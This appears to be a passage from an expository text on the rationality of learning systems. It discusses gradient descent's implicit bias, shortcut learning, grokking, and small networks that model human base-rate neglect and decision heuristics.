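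A small gap also doesn't mean that an agent is rational. An agent that makes the same serious mistake in training and in deployment has a gap of zero. The true values are usually unknown, so the practical version of the measure uses learned estimates instead. If these are the agent's own final estimates, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, its measured loss is zero no matter how wrong the estimates are.

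Even with the true values available, the measure could not detect a violation of transitivity. Qian and colleagues describe their notion of rationality as "local and immediate", but the losses add up to something familiar. Write V*(s) for the value of the best action in state s. On average, the loss at step h is V*(s_h) − r_h − V*(s_{h+1}), where r_h is the reward at that step. When these are added over an episode, each V* in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. What remains is

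total expected loss = V*(s₁) − expected total reward

Regret is the reward the agent could have earned minus the reward it did earn. Two policies that earn the same reward have the same regret, whether or not their choices are consistent. By this standard, the shorebird with circular preferences is perfectly rational, and a bird that sticks to a fixed ranking of foods is not.

Newcomb's problem falls outside the framework, which assumes that the environment does not react to the policy. Applying the loss formula anyway gives a strange result. The best policy is one-boxing, which earns 10. Two-boxing would earn 15 if the environment stayed as it is under that policy, so the one-boxer would have a loss of 5. The two-boxer earns only 5 but would have no loss and so count as perfectly rational.

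Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are rules about how choices from different menus should relate to each other. To test whether a policy breaks them, researchers have to offer it overlapping menus and compare its choices, as they do when they test language models for coherence.

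## Which solutions gradient descent finds first

The theorems about foragers and Newcomb's problem concern either the best policy for an objective or the policies that learning can converge to. A large network can usually converge to many different solutions, because sound rules, shortcuts and memorised tables can all fit the same training data. A training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Much of this bias depends on which weights grow first.

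### Two features

Suppose a model has to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, from two numerical features. Feature 1 is either 3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Feature 2 is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always matches the label. The sign of feature 2 is therefore enough to classify every example correctly.

Logistic regression gives the features weights w₁ and w₂, computes the sum s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and has a loss of log(1 + e^(−ys)). A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of

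y · xᵢ / (1 + e^(ys))

Here 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero it is ½ for every example, so the averages are

- for feature 1, ½ × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2
- for feature 2, ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

The weight on the unreliable feature therefore grows almost five times as fast. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the exact average gradient at every step, training goes like this:

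| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.56 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 9.9 | 0.0042 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 19.2 | 0.00004 | 100% |

For about the first 400 steps, the model follows feature 1 whenever the two features disagree, so it gets one example in ten wrong. It starts following feature 2 when 0.5w₂ exceeds 3w₁. If training stops before then, the model still relies on feature 1, which is right 90% of the time, even though feature 2 is always right.

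The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. To find the classifier with the largest margin, look for the shortest weight vector that makes ys at least 1 on every example. Here that means

3w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1 and −3w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives w₂ ≥ 2. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 satisfy both, and any other value of w₁ would make the vector longer. So the maximum-margin solution gives the unreliable feature no weight.

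Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent heads for this solution on any data that a linear rule can separate. The weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all data sets. Nothing in the loss mentions margins. The reason is that an example the model already classifies confidently adds exponentially little to the gradient, so the examples closest to the boundary end up controlling the direction.

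The approach is very slow. The error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. In the table, w₁ settles at (log 3)/3, or about 0.37, and becomes negligible relative to w₂ only because w₂ keeps growing. Between 10,000 and a million steps, the loss falls a hundredfold, but the ratio of w₁ to w₂ only halves, from 0.037 to 0.019. This slow convergence explains why further training can improve a classifier that no longer makes any training errors. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

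The maximum-margin solution doesn't always rely mainly on the feature one would want. If feature 1 agreed with the label in *every* training example, the maximum-margin weights would be proportional to the sizes of the features, 3 and 0.5, and feature 1 would supply 97% of the weighted sum. If the sign of feature 1 then reversed in use, the model would be wrong every time.

### Gradient starvation

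Learning one feature also slows the learning of another. On its own, w₁ would settle at about 0.73, where the model would give the wrong label a probability of 10% on ordinary examples and 90% on the exceptions. At that point the gradient for feature 2 is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09, down from 0.25 at the start. If feature 1 had no exceptions, the gradient for feature 2 would keep falling towards zero.

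*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of it for very wide networks, whose outputs are close to linear in their weights. They say that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and some training examples involve both.

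In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. The network learned a sensible curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

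Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so the network can't become extremely confident from one feature alone. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned to use colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could override them.

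This result looks better than it is, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the method using the test environment, as is usual on this task. Colored MNIST is also a poor example of a network failing to find the best available rule. Its designers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the shape of a digit predicts the training label at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so a network that relied on it was close to the optimum of its objective. The mistake was to assume that the test data would resemble the training data.

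### Experiments on simplicity and availability

By 2020 researchers had collected many cases of networks that did well for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that these were symptoms of one problem and pointed to parallels in animals and students. Researchers can rarely tell from real-world data whether a network could have learned the better rule, so the next experiments used artificial data.

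Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, on which positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, needs four. They then built data sets whose features all predicted the label perfectly and differed only in simplicity.

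Shuffling one feature at a time among the test examples showed which features a trained network used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features together left accuracy unchanged, even when there were 249 of them and only one linear feature. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

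In a more realistic version, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images using only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

In these cases the networks lost no accuracy on the training distribution, but in another test they did. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and paired it with 7-slab features that were always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Yet they fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions. This is a variant of gradient starvation in which a network with room to memorise has a second way of removing the errors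 that might have led it to the better feature.

Simplicity is only one reason why a feature may be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their main experiments, they varied a feature's availability by changing its size in the input, much as feature 1 above is six times the size of feature 2. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal when features are correlated.

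When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if it was 64 times larger. Deeper networks showed this bias more strongly, while linear models were relatively unbiased. Hermann and colleagues proved, for very wide two-layer networks and with some approximations, that the bias is absent from linear networks but present in those with a common kind of nonlinear unit. The linear result fits the two-feature example, in which a linear model finds the right feature if training lasts long enough. The bias also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. An image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

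### Later theory and tests

Recent theory supports the idea that networks learn simple solutions before complex ones, but defines "simple" more technically. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple solution as one that the same architecture could express with few units, which are neurons in a plain network and attention heads in a transformer. Training often passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. Each saddle corresponds to the solution of a narrower network. The loss stays flat near a saddle, then drops as the network starts using another unit.

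In the linear case, the order comes from exponential growth. When weights start small, those along a direction whose correlation with the output has strength s grow like e^(st), where t is training time. For example, if the weights along two directions with strengths 2 and 1 both start at 0.0001, then after 5 units of time the first has reached 2.2 and the second only 0.015, so the first direction is almost fully learned before the second has grown noticeably. The same architecture can learn smoothly instead of in stages if its weights start at a different scale.

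Researchers have also looked for the source of the bias. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on Colored MNIST learn the features with the greatest variance, the colours, early in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that shortcuts can dominate even when the margin is controlled, so a bias towards large margins cannot be the only cause. Gradient descent may not be the only cause either, since *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that optimisers that use no gradients also tend to find simple solutions, perhaps because these solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. In its own experiments, networks relied on a few coarse image patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

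Shah and colleagues' most extreme finding now looks less general. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the stacked digits and vehicles. By working with the leading components of the weights, it consistently finds networks that do use the vehicle.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of data decides which rule wins. They treat learning as compression, in which the best rule p for N examples minimises

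L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule costs because its predictions are imperfect. An invented example shows what follows:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 100 | 0.5 |
| Shape of the digit | 1,100 | 0.1 |
| Shape, plus a watermark that reveals where the image came from | 5,100 | 0 |

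The colour rule has the lowest total up to 2,500 examples, and the shape rule has the lowest total from 2,500 to 40,000. Beyond 40,000, the watermark is worth learning. If the watermarks are uninformative on images from new sources, adding data first makes the model more reliable on those images and later makes it less reliable.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches separately on a version of Colored MNIST with watermarks. The data-set sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. That is impressive, but they estimated the bits needed to describe a rule from how quickly a network learns it when the other features carry no information. The theory therefore partly predicts how networks learn features together from how they learn each one separately.

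The theory also leaves out how long training takes to find a rule. This mattered a lot in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026). The tasks were parities, in which the model must determine whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even. In one comparison, a transformer with twice the width, twice as many training steps and thirty times as many examples did worse, and it hadn't learned the training data within the allotted steps. The effect weakened but did not vanish when Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data.

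Plain multilayer networks improved steadily with more data and eventually learned complex features that the transformers missed, but they were less robust to noise. The strength of the simplicity bias seems to depend on the architecture. The comparison is rough because, at the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and their learning rate and regularisation also differed.

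Noise can make the best rule for the training data simpler than the true rule. Suppose the correct output is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of flipping before it reaches the model. Even when the input is three 1s, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore always 0.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Trapped by simplicity* by training transformers on noisy bits and testing them on clean ones. The transformers succeeded on some parity and majority functions, for which the best rule is the same with or without noise. They generally failed the clean test on random functions of a few bits, despite scoring close to the optimum on noisy data. Peters and colleagues attribute these failures to the simplicity bias combined with the simplicity of the rule that is best on noisy data. They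 could also get transformers stuck on a wrong rule that did about as well on noisy data as the right one. Adding a loss term based on how sensitive the output is to single bits let the transformers get past the wrong rule. However, when the best rule for noisy data differs from the true function, even a learner with no bias would fail the clean test.

### Shallow algorithms that are exactly right

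"Shortcut" has a second meaning in computer science that doesn't imply a mistake. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that read symbols one at a time and update a state after each. The direct way to simulate such a machine on T symbols takes T sequential steps. A transformer processes all the symbols at once and has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than T. The paper defines a shortcut as a family of networks that reproduces every state correctly while its depth grows more slowly than T.

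Parity is the easiest case. The machine has two states, even and odd, and each 1 flips the state. Processing the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 one symbol at a time gives the states odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. A transformer can instead count the 1s up to each position in parallel, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and then check whether each count is odd. This takes one layer for any length. The same method works for a counter that wraps around at 12, except that the last step takes the remainder after division by 12.

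For other machines, one can combine updates in pairs. The effects of two consecutive symbols on the state are combined into one, then the effects of two such pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols need about 7 rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of reasonable size can follow any finite machine this way, with depth proportional to log T. For a large class of machines, a depth that does not depend on T is enough, and two layers suffice for a walker on a line with a wall at each end. For the remaining machines, constant depth is impossible unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is false.

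These results guarantee that weights exist which give the right state for every input of length T, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 machines. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. Memorising could not explain this, because training included at most a million sequences and there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones. Many runs were unstable.

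The learned solutions became less accurate when the inputs changed. On parity, accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks were counting the 1s and then looking up whether the count was odd, and accuracy did depend on how many 1s a sequence contained. This explanation is plausible because the chance that even one of a million random 100-bit sequences contains 80 or more 1s is below one in a thousand, so training would give a network almost no opportunity to learn that 80 is even. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and only needs to remember the current state, stayed at 100%, as did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out the intermediate states and attend mostly to recent ones.

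Counting and then checking the remainder is a sound procedure for parity. It becomes a bad shortcut only when a network has learned to check the remainder just for the counts it saw in training. Someone who finds a network skipping steps therefore still has to check whether it skips them correctly.

### When longer training replaces a poor rule

A network that has memorised its training data sometimes goes on to learn the general rule. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, and named it grokking. Addition modulo 97, for example, has 9,409 possible questions, such as 50 + 60, which equals 13. A network trained on half of them can memorise those answers, but this doesn't help it answer the other half. In the typical run that *ILDR* (2026) describes, training accuracy soon becomes nearly perfect while accuracy on new questions stays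 poor. Accuracy on new questions then rises sharply, sometimes thousands of steps after the training loss has flattened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term grokking for runs with this long gap and warns against applying it to every late improvement.

One explanation is that two circuits compete inside the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) summarises a version in which the memorising circuit forms quickly, while the general one forms slowly but can give the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit, even though both already fit the training data.

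This is strong evidence that gradient descent does not always settle for a shortcut. The rule a network has learned at a given moment may only be the first one it found. Marty and colleagues go further and call memorising the rational choice when there are too few examples to justify the complexity of a rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which more data could shorten the wait for the general solution, as Marty and colleagues' account would suggest. The timing also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty, according to *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026).

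It is less clear how far this extends to large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents longer training as one possible answer to the shortage of human-written text, because grokking needs no additional data. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes more cautiously that the clearest demonstrations come from small algorithmic tasks and that nobody knows whether the effect always occurs with natural data.

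Grokking also replaces a particular kind of poor rule, a memorised table, which weight decay works against because it needs large weights. A shortcut that the data support can need only small weights, in which case weight decay helps preserve it. In the two-feature example, the reliable feature is small and needs a large weight. Suppose the loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). If λ is above about 0.019, the weights that minimise this loss still make the model follow feature 1 whenever the features disagree, and the model gets one example in ten wrong however long it trains.

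## Small networks trained to judge probabilities and choose between options

Psychologists have trained small networks on the kinds of tasks they give people, such as judging which of two urns a ball came from. If such a network makes a mistake that people also make, it cannot have copied the mistake from them, because its training data contain no human answers.

### Learning to infer

People make two opposite mistakes with probabilities. One, seen in the cab puzzle, is to neglect the base rate, or prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky found the same error when they gave people a description of Jack, who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Raising the share of engineers in Jack's group from 30% to 70% raised the average estimate of the probability that he was an engineer only from 50% to 55%.

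The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students had earlier found the reverse. They told people how many red and blue poker chips each kind of bag held, then showed them chips from one bag. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this under-reaction "conservatism".

One equation covers both errors. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A person's judgements then roughly follow

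log posterior odds = α_P · log prior odds + α_L · log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The same person can show both base-rate neglect, which means that α_P is below 1, and conservatism, which means that α_L is below 1.

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that both errors come from a system that has learned to approximate Bayes' rule with limited capacity. Exact inference is often too expensive. A doctor who considers 20 diseases, any of which may occur together, faces 2²⁰ or about a million possible diagnoses. Instead of starting afresh with each patient, the doctor can use a network whose weights φ carry over from one case to the next. The best weights minimise

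E_query[ KL( Q_φ(h | d) ‖ P(h | d) ) ]

Here d is everything the question states, P is the correct posterior and Q_φ is the network's answer. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with correct probability p and answer q, the KL divergence is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero only when q equals p. The average weights each kind of question by how often it occurs in training (the query distribution), so errors on rare questions add little to the total.

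Suppose the prior is almost always close to 0.5 in training. A network that ignores the prior and uses only the evidence is exactly right when the prior is 0.5. With a prior of 0.45 and a likelihood ratio of 4, it outputs 0.8 instead of 0.77, for a divergence of 0.003. If the prior is 0.1 and the evidence is the same, the correct odds are (0.1/0.9) × 4 = 4/9, so the posterior is 4/13, or 0.31. The network still outputs 0.8, and the divergence is 0.52, about 150 times as large. But if only one training question in a thousand looks like this, it adds just 0.0005 to the average loss. A network would correct the error anyway if it had spare capacity. Otherwise, correcting it would make the network less accurate on more common questions.

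Training can also produce conservatism. If the priors vary widely but the evidence is nearly always weak, a network can save computation by repeating the prior. A network trained this way answers 0.1 on the same test question.

### Adding six units

*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) describes the simulations, in which the network took in the prior, the contents of two urns and the balls drawn, and passed them through a single layer of hidden units. Training needed only the prior times the likelihood, rather than the correct posterior. This product is easy to compute because it doesn't require a sum over all the hypotheses.

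With two hidden units and questions from 15 earlier experiments, the network reproduced three findings about people: under-reaction to evidence was common, increased with the number of balls drawn, and increased as the urns became easier to tell apart. The network also gave too little weight to priors. These errors all arose because it compressed extreme answers into a narrow range. Once the true log-odds passed 5 (a probability of about 99.3%), it gave nearly the same answer however much stronger the evidence became.

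With eight hidden units, the weight on evidence was very close to 1 and base-rate neglect mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that limited capacity caused the errors, because the questions and the objective stayed the same. Changing the training questions also affected the answers. When 90% of the training draws gave almost no information about which urn was in use, nearly all of a two-unit network's answers fell between about 0.27 and 0.73.

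The network also lost some kinds of information more than others. If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, but nobody knows which side, then five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both make a bias towards heads 88% likely, because each result has five more heads than tails. People respond more to the lopsidedness of the result than to the number of spins. On a scale where Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1, people's weights were 0.81 for lopsidedness and 0.31 for sample size, and the network's were 0.67 and 0.48. Lopsidedness accounted for more of the variation in the correct answers to the training questions, so a network that could not track everything gained more by tracking lopsidedness.

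The theory predicts that changing the questions people practise on should change their errors. Dasgupta tested this with 201 people. On each trial a wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, and participants saw the odds on the wheel, the contents of both urns and the colour of one ball. For 80 trials, one group had informative wheels (70% to 90% for one urn) and nearly uninformative urns (50% or 60% of one colour). The other group had the reverse. Both groups then answered the same test questions. The weights below come from those questions, alongside those of simulated participants that saw the same trials:

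| Practice trials | People: prior | People: evidence | Network: prior | Network: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative priors | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The effect was in the predicted direction, and people's ignorance of the numbers cannot explain it, because the numbers were on the screen. However, practice changed people's weight on the prior by only 0.10, compared with 0.51 for the network. This may be because people brought years of other judgements to the task, but if so, the simulation leaves out most of what determines their answers.

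The theory may also explain why people use base rates more in the cab problem when they see more than one. Experimenters usually tell each participant only one base rate, and people tend to neglect it. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, participants who saw two different base rates used them more. A network trained on a single base rate cannot learn how the base rate affects the answer, and the simulated network ignored it completely. When trained on both 85% and 15%, the network used the base rate, though less than Bayes' rule requires. The simulation assumes that participants have never met any other question about probability, which Dasgupta acknowledges is extreme.

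People also follow Bayes' rule more closely when the numbers in a question resemble those they know from life. Similarly, the network's answers correlated at 0.78 with the correct ones when the test posteriors came from the training distribution, and at 0.14 when they came from a different one.

None of this shows that brains contain a layer of two units or that the two-unit network was bounded-optimal. Dasgupta says the number of units has no literal biological meaning.

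### Heuristics as short programs

The urn network was limited by having few units, but a network can also be limited by penalising the length of its description. Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, use this method to explain when a decision-maker should rely on one cue, weight all cues equally, or do neither.

The networks must choose which of two options scores higher on a hidden criterion. Each option has four numerical features, and the criterion is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights stay fixed for ten choices and then change. After each choice, the network receives feedback on which option was better.

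A recurrent network reads each pair of options and the outcome, updates its internal state, and estimates how much each feature matters. Training runs over many such tasks and teaches the network how to learn from ten examples, a method called meta-learning. Its own weights Θ then stay fixed, and only its state changes within a task. The loss is

E[ −Σ log p(correct choice) ] + β · KL( q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ) )

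The first term measures how well the network predicts. The second measures the information needed to specify its weights, given a prior p that favours weights of zero. A higher β therefore favours simpler networks. Having fewer training examples has the same effect in Marty and colleagues' compression theory.

Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments:

- When the features came in order of importance, the network used only the top one. It still had to learn whether high values of that feature were good or bad.
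- When high values were always good but the order of importance was unknown, the network added the features up with equal weights.
- When it had neither kind of information, it learned a separate weight for each feature.

The researchers measured how unequal the networks' feature weights were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For four features, it is 0 if all the weights are equal and 0.75 if one feature has all the weight. Without the penalty on description length, networks leaned towards the heuristics over the first few choices but then spread out over many different weightings. To settle on a heuristic, a network therefore needed the penalty as well as knowledge of the environment.

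In the human version, students predicted which of two aliens would win a sports contest:

| What participants knew | Participants | Rule that best described most of them | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 28 | One cue (23 people) | 68% |
| Direction of each feature | 24 | Equal weights (all 24) | 74% |
| Neither, with only two features | 27 | The penalised network (22 people) | 72% |

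These results are surprising because participants could freely view all the features, and in most earlier studies where information was freely available, people weighed and combined several cues. Participants with a higher fitted penalty also tended to answer faster, as expected if they used simpler rules.

The comparison somewhat favours the heuristics, though. The "ideal observer" in the comparison never used the information about order or direction, which the participants had. In the third experiment, Binz and colleagues switched to two features after many participants scored close to chance with four. They also trained a separate network for each environment, on tasks from the same generator as the experiment. The results show which rule is worth the resources it uses in each environment, but not how a person or a single network would learn all three rules and recognise when to use each.

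### When ignoring information improves predictions

In the alien contest, simple rules reduce description length but lose some accuracy. Less-is-more effects are different because a rule that ignores information also predicts better, as when take-the-best outperforms regression on new cities.

Take-the-best sometimes makes exactly the same choices as the full weighted sum. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. Research reviewed by Binz and colleagues found that such structures are fairly common in real decision problems, and that both take-the-best and equal weighting do well when there are few observations per cue. Take-the-best suits cues that differ greatly in reliability, and equal weighting suits cues that are about equally reliable.

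The number of observations matters because of the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that two uncorrelated cues of unit variance have true weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and the outcome has a noise variance of 4. Estimating both weights from n observations adds an error of about 8/n to each prediction. Estimating one common weight adds 4/n from sampling, plus a constant 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 because the true weights are not equal. The two methods add the same error at 50 observations.

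There is also a compromise, which is to estimate both weights and then shrink the difference between them. In Bayesian terms, this corresponds to a prior belief that half the difference is close to zero, with some variance v. The estimated difference is multiplied by v/(v + 2/n). An infinitely strong prior (v = 0) gives equal weights, and an infinitely weak one gives the separate estimates. With v = 0.04, which matches the true difference, the errors are:

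| Observations | Separate weights | Equal weights | Shrunken difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.036 |

In *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, Parpart, Jones and Love extend lasso and ridge regression, two standard ways of penalising large weights, into Bayesian models. As the priors become more extreme, the models provably turn into two classic heuristics, take-the-best and tallying (the equal-weight rule for yes-or-no cues). In all simulations in their fuller paper, *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2017), models with intermediate priors predicted better than the heuristics.

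These simulations change how the less-is-more effect should be interpreted. The heuristics beat regression because they build in a reasonable guess about the environment, whereas regression has to learn everything from a small sample. But ignoring information completely was never the best option in these simulations. A learner with enough computing power should instead give doubtful information a low weight. The argument for ignoring such information completely then has to rest on the computation or memory that a more refined rule requires, as it does for Binz and colleagues.

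### Networks that weighed evidence correctly

In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from the psychology of perception. The networks came close to the statistical optimum, even though their feedback was only the true value or the right category, never a probability. The urn simulations therefore do not show that networks are naturally bad at probability.

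A network trained with log loss can learn probabilities from the right answers alone. If an input belongs to category 1 70% of the time, the prediction that minimises the average loss is 0.7. With enough capacity and data, the network therefore moves towards the correct posterior without anyone having to calculate it.

In the simplest task, the network estimates one quantity from two noisy signals, as a person might judge an object's size by sight and touch. The best estimate weights each signal by its reliability. If one signal is five times as reliable as the other, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. Orhan and Ma trained a network on just 50 examples in which both signals were equally weak or equally strong, where a plain average would have done almost as well. When tested on signals that differed in reliability, the network still shifted weight toward the more reliable one, over a 25-fold range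 of relative reliability.

The way the signals reached the network largely explains why it did not learn the plain average. Each signal arrived as the activity of a group of simulated neurons, and more reliable signals produced more activity. Adding up the activity therefore gives the more reliable signal more influence, which made the correct rule easy to learn. The urn network, by contrast, received its priors and likelihoods as separate numbers and had to learn how to combine them. As with the large and small features in the shortcut experiments, what a network learns depends on the form of its input as well as the information in it.

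In another test, Orhan and Ma trained networks to give only a best estimate, froze their hidden layers, and used these as input to a new network that had to add a third signal. This required information about how reliable the first estimate was, and the new network performed near the optimum. The hidden layers had therefore kept much of the information about uncertainty, although the original output did not include it.

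These findings are compatible with the urn simulations, where a network with eight hidden units also came close to Bayes' rule. Networks trained by gradient descent can learn to weigh evidence properly, so base-rate neglect in a trained network needs a specific explanation, such as too little capacity or too few training questions where the base rate matters.

### The inverse base-rate effect

People sometimes favour the rarer outcome instead of merely neglecting the base rate, an error psychologists call the inverse base-rate effect. Suppose that patients with symptoms A and B always have a common disease, patients with A and C always have a rare one, and the common disease occurs three times as often. People tend to choose the common disease for a patient with A alone, which is sensible, but the rare one for a patient with B and C. If B and C are equally strong evidence, the base rate makes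 the common disease 75% likely.

No patient in training has both B and C, so how the learner diagnoses that combination does not affect its training score. The effect must come from how the learner generalises from the patients it has seen. A plain linear network does not produce the effect. If it starts with zero weights and learns in small steps, it favours the common disease for B and C throughout training, and this preference gradually fades to a tie.

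The leading theories add attention that shifts after mistakes. In these theories, people learn the common disease early and wrongly apply it to patients with A and C. Correcting this error draws their attention to C, which later outweighs B when the two appear together. In *Errorless Irrationality*, Dome and Wills (2026) tested whether the effect needs such corrections. In one experiment, participants read sentences that gave the symptoms and the disease together, so they had nothing to predict. In another, they memorised arrangements of shapes without knowing which shape stood for the disease. When B and C appeared together, participants still made the "rare" choice 67% of the time in the first experiment and 73% in the second.

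To explain this, Dome and Wills built a network called OSCAR, which learns to reproduce the whole pattern it receives, treating symptoms and diseases alike. Symptom A is always present and becomes linked to everything, especially the common disease. For the network to get the rare cases right, C must strongly suppress the common disease, while B needs to suppress the rare one only weakly. When B and C appear together, C's suppression outweighs B's, so the network chooses the rare disease.

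"Errorless" is slightly misleading, because OSCAR still learns by gradient descent on an error, which it computes from the input itself, without a teacher. Language models also take their training targets from the data, so the absence of a human marking their answers doesn't protect them from this sort of bias.

The evidence for OSCAR is weaker than the evidence for the effect. On the standard version of the task, an older model with a separate teaching signal fitted people's behaviour better by most measures. OSCAR's advantage is that it also covers the two new experiments, on which Dome and Wills could not run the older models. They also excluded about half the participants in the experiment with shapes, so most of those who remained had learned the patterns well.

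### From toy networks to large models

Dasgupta's network neglected base rates even though it was not trained on human text, so a language model that makes the same error may not have learned it from people.

The limits in these experiments have different remedies. The urn network needed more units, a regression that overfits needs more observations or a better prior, and Binz's networks would need a smaller penalty for complexity. A large model may have ample capacity overall but have seen few examples of a particular kind of question, and on those questions it resembles a learner with a small sample.

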